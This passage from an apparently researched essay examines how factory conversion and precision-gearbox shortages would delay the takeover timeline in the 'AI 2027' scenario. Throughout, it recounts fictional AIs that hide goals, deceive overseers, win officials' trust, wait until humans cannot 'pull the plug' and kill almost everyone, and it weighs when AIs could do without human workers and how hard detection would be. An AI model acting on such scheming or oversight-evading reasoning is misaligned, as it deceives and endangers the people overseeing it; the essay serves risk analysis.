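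Whether factories could get enough parts depends on what share of the million robots are humanoids, which AI 2027 never gives. If a tenth are humanoids and the rest are vehicles, drones and machine tools that need no precision reducers, the 1.2 million humanoids a year would need 2.4 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. That is within reach by 2028, since Epoch AI expects output to at least double by then even without a rush. If half are humanoids, they would need 12 times today's output, which is close to impossible by the same date.

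Replacing humanoids with ordinary industrial arms would ease the shortage of planetary reducers but slightly worsen the shortage of cycloidal ones, because an arm uses 4.5 cycloidal reducers, slightly more than a humanoid that has four. Drone production could grow fastest. Epoch AI considers 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030, since companies can assemble drones without specially built factories. Drones could serve the military buildup in the race ending very well, but they can't install heavy equipment such as a press.

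### Robots that build robots

One could also argue that Epoch AI's estimate is too low because it leaves out robots that help build the next factories. Epoch AI agrees that this feedback would eventually be crucial and would shorten its timelines after the first few waves of production.

One reader of Todd's article for 80,000 Hours argued that the feedback might not need new heavy machinery, because hobbyists can make good mechanical hands and so dexterous robot hands should be able to make more such hands. Another reader estimated that small self-reproducing robots could double in number every five weeks, because a machine a quarter the size does most manufacturing jobs about four times faster. He still thought it would take on the order of five years to reach a billion robots.

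The argument about hands applies better to workshop assembly than to making reducers. A skilled person can assemble a robot hand from bought gears and motors, but can't file a strain wave gear to within a few micrometers. Robots would need the same grinding machines people use, and those machines are in short supply in the first year.

Extra labor would also help less at first than later. Epoch AI expects that building ten million humanoids a year would require 160,000 workers or fewer, a small number for a country in an emergency. Today's robots wouldn't add much to that workforce. In a 2026 survey of autonomous robots' abilities, Rivière and Denain find that companies have deployed them commercially for navigation, but not for most industrial or household tasks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Agility has shown high reliability in some specific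 jobs, but not in a general-purpose humanoid. Superintelligence should fix much of this by writing better control software. The best early use for the improved robots might be tedious precision work such as calibrating force sensors, where skilled people are scarce.

The delay in setting up each new factory then limits how fast the loop can run. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, from the same series as Binder's growth calculations, finds that such delays slow growth only a little when an economy takes much longer to double than to build, but become the main limit on growth when the two times are similar. Suppose, for example, that an industry each year produces new equipment worth as much as the industry itself. If the equipment starts working at once, the industry doubles in about eight months. If the equipment takes six months to install, doubling takes about twelve. If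 the factories then become ten times as productive, the industry would double every 25 days without the delay, but still needs about three months with it.

In the race ending, about thirteen months pass between Agent-5's first use and production of a million robots a month. If it takes six months to equip a gear plant, robots from the first round of plants could help equip one more round before the end of 2028. For two rounds to increase output 24-fold, each would have to multiply it by almost five, and people and existing toolmakers would have to equip nearly all of the first round. In the slowdown ending, only four or five months pass between the first purchases and the projected million, so even the first round of gear plants wouldn't be ready in time.

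## What changes in the scenario if conversion takes years?

Slower conversion would delay the deaths in AI 2027's race ending much more than the loss of control that leads to them, because Agent-5 has hidden goals and the trust of senior officials before anyone converts a car plant for it. If reaching a million robots a month took three years instead of one, and nothing else changed, the AIs would kill almost everyone in about mid-2032 instead of mid-2030. If it took five years, the date would be about mid-2034.

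### The dates with slower factories

The table counts from December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in AI 2027. The first column of dates follows the original race ending, in which production reaches a million robots a month twelve months later, in December 2028. In the other columns, that milestone moves, and every event that depends on the factories moves by the same amount.

| Event in the race ending | 12 months | 36 months | 60 months |
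|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all the coding in AI research | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 | November 2027 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Leading officials talk to Agent-5 daily | December 2027 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| Special economic zones open | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |
| A million robots a month | December 2028 | December 2030 | December 2032 |
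| Both countries have large stocks of new weapons | 2029 | By 2031 | By 2033 |
| The US and China agree on a joint AI | 2029 | 2029 to 2031 | 2029 to 2033 |
| Zones spread around the world | Late 2029 | Late 2031 | Late 2033 |
| The AI kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2034 |

The timing of the agreement is the hardest to predict. Under the agreement, a jointly designed system called Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, and secretly inherits the goals of both. The replacement happens in data centers and needs no robots. In AI 2027, the arms build-up creates the pressure for a deal, and a smaller build-up might create less. But companies can assemble drones without specially built factories, so some of the weapons would still arrive on time. China also asks for a pause as early as November 2027. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in probably most of the war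 games his team ran, leaders strongly wanted some kind of deal.

If the agreement still came in 2029 but converting the factories took longer, Consensus-1 would be the only superintelligence for three to five years, instead of about one, before it turned against people.

The later dates in the table are probably too early, because whatever slowed the first conversions would slow the next factories too. In the original story, eighteen months pass between production reaching a million robots a month and the killing. If output doubles every year, it grows 2.8-fold in that time. If it doubled every two years, the same growth would take three years, and the 36-month case would end in December 2033. However, the AI in the original story waits until mid-2030 to improve its odds, even though everyone knows by late 2029 that it could overpower them. Acting sooner could make up perhaps half a year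 of the delay.

### What happens before the factories

Automating AI research takes chips and electricity, and in AI 2027 it is finished by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI companies to automate their own research first, so most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do now when superintelligence arrives.

A delay at a car plant in 2028 can't change the AIs' hidden goals, which come from earlier training. Agent-4 learns to value success at its tasks, and to value honesty only where its trainers can check it. After the oversight committee votes in October 2027 to keep using it, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests.

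Agent-5 gains its influence through ordinary lobbying and useful advice. The AI Futures Project thinks the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, a year before robot production reaches a million a month.

That may be slightly too pessimistic. In the same month, Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". Officials may no longer want to switch it off, but people still run the power stations and replace broken servers. How long people keep doing that work does depend on how quickly the factories are converted.

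Factory delays could also make Agent-5 lose some of the military's trust. It wins over the military by promising new weapons within a few months, and generals who were still waiting two years later might listen to its critics. A superintelligence would presumably foresee the delay and promise less, but that would make it harder to win the military over in the first place.

### When could the AIs do without people?

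Kokotajlo told Patel that misaligned AIs wouldn't want a war with humans while they needed humans to maintain their computers. He therefore split the future after superintelligence into two periods. In the first, the AIs build a robot economy that could keep running and growing if all humans died. In the second, that economy develops things like nanobots. He said the important parts of the scenario depend only on the first period, and that he wouldn't mind if nanobots took a hundred years.

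Car plants are converted in the first period, so their conversion is one of the few industrial details that matter to the plot. If that period lasted until about 2040, as Patel guessed, the killing would come about ten years later. In that exchange, Kokotajlo treated the difference as a question of timing and didn't say that the delay would improve the outcome.

He told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind about the speed if there were a specific bottleneck that even a superintelligence couldn't get past quickly, such as too little of some element. He had looked into a few minerals that people suggested, and none came close to being one. The precision gearboxes in robot joints are a better candidate, since the world makes so few of them. But companies can build more gear plants, so a gearbox shortage would lengthen the first period without blocking it.

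Reaching a million robots a month wouldn't make the AIs independent immediately, because they also need enough robots in total. If output climbed evenly to a million a month during 2028 and then doubled every year, the factories would have made about 38 million robots by mid-2030. A three-year climb would produce about 12 million by then, and a five-year climb 7 or 8 million.

Asterisk held a debate between Lee and Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. One of the questions was how many robots would be enough. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number without any human mental or physical work. She thinks AIs would need to reach that point before they could wipe out humanity.

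Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, by about 2036. In her January post *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) had called five to ten years plausible. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Even Cotra's 2036 date is about six years later than the takeover in AI 2027, though she isn't assuming that superintelligence arrives in 2027.

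Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement is about what holds today's robots back. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them. Companies already make thousands of humanoids, and if smarter AI could make them useful, companies would only need to build more. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from ready. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

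Lee also expects companies to keep choosing specialized machines, such as arms bolted to the floor, that do 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. The remaining work is scattered across the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone in Chile. He thinks an AI civilization would need at least millions of people for a long time. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with only thousands of people. She expects general-purpose robots to learn the odd jobs at about the same time, much as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

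Some of Lee's reasons are commercial, and they would matter less to an AI that wanted independence above all else. If every robot broke down once a week and each repair took another robot a whole day, repairs would use about a seventh of the robots' working time and a lot of spare parts. That would be terrible for a business, but perhaps tolerable for an AI that didn't need to make a profit. The leftover tasks that no robot can do are a better objection, since making more robots doesn't help with them.

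Cotra recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Lee thinks self-sufficiency is plausible in twenty years at the earliest, which would leave at least ten years for the physical side, close to Patel's guess.

Cotra also thinks superintelligences might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, before robots become self-sufficient. If that worked, car plants could be irrelevant. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop.

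Lee and Cotra agree fairly well on what to watch. Lee would see a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. Successfully converting car plants would produce that evidence. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next few years, or if automation stopped spreading through chip and power production.

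### Would a slower build-up be safer?

The scenario would probably be somewhat safer if conversion took years, though by less than the number of extra years suggests. The AI would depend on people for longer, and people would have more chances to catch it.

Patel argued that a conspiracy of AIs spread across the economy should be hard to keep up, because sooner or later a copy that had lost contact with the others would give an account that didn't match theirs. Kokotajlo answered that this already happens in the scenario. The company finds warning signs in 2027, applies a shallow fix and carries on because of the race with China. He expects people to react the same way to later incidents, when they depend more on the AI and are more afraid of Chinese weapons. Alexander added that people explain away each incident as a quirk of training, and that after some point no further mistake by the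 AI worries anyone.

A delay helps less if people's chance of catching the AI falls over time. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance each year of catching the AI and stopping it. Starting in December 2027, their total chance is 23% if the killing happens in mid-2030 and 50% if it happens in mid-2034. But in AI 2027, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery, so the annual chance may fall. If it starts at 10% and halves each year, the total is about 16% by mid-2030 and below 19% by mid-2034, so the four extra years add little to the chance of stopping the AI.

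Dependence on human workers is useful only if the workers know they have a reason to stop. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with a society where an AI made all the decisions and gave them orders through earpieces. But workers in the zones are just accepting a very well-paid job, and each sees only a small part of the plan.

Slower conversion would also keep the AI dependent on a large number of people for longer. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions to sustain today's AIs. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. It is much harder to coerce or recruit millions of people without anyone noticing.

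A longer build-up would also be exposed to more political change. In the original story, production reaches a million robots per month before the president elected in November 2028 takes office. In the 60-month case, it reaches that rate only after the 2032 presidential election. Both winners would probably have Agent-5 among their advisers, but a new government might still bring in people who distrusted it.

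Rival AI companies might help more. In July 2027 they are only about six months behind OpenBrain, so by 2031 some could have their own superintelligences, and one outside the conspiracy could expose it. AI 2027 gives some reason to doubt that it would, since in 2028 the Chinese AI works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it instead.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a safer outcome, relies mainly on delaying superintelligence, not on slow factories. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a later interview with Kokotajlo, say that AI development would pause in the mid-2030s at systems that outdo top human experts, and countries would cap growth at one doubling a year. The economy would already be growing by about 85% in 2032–33. The AI Futures Project evidently thinks people could live with very fast industrial growth if they could trust the AIs directing it. Even under this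 plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.
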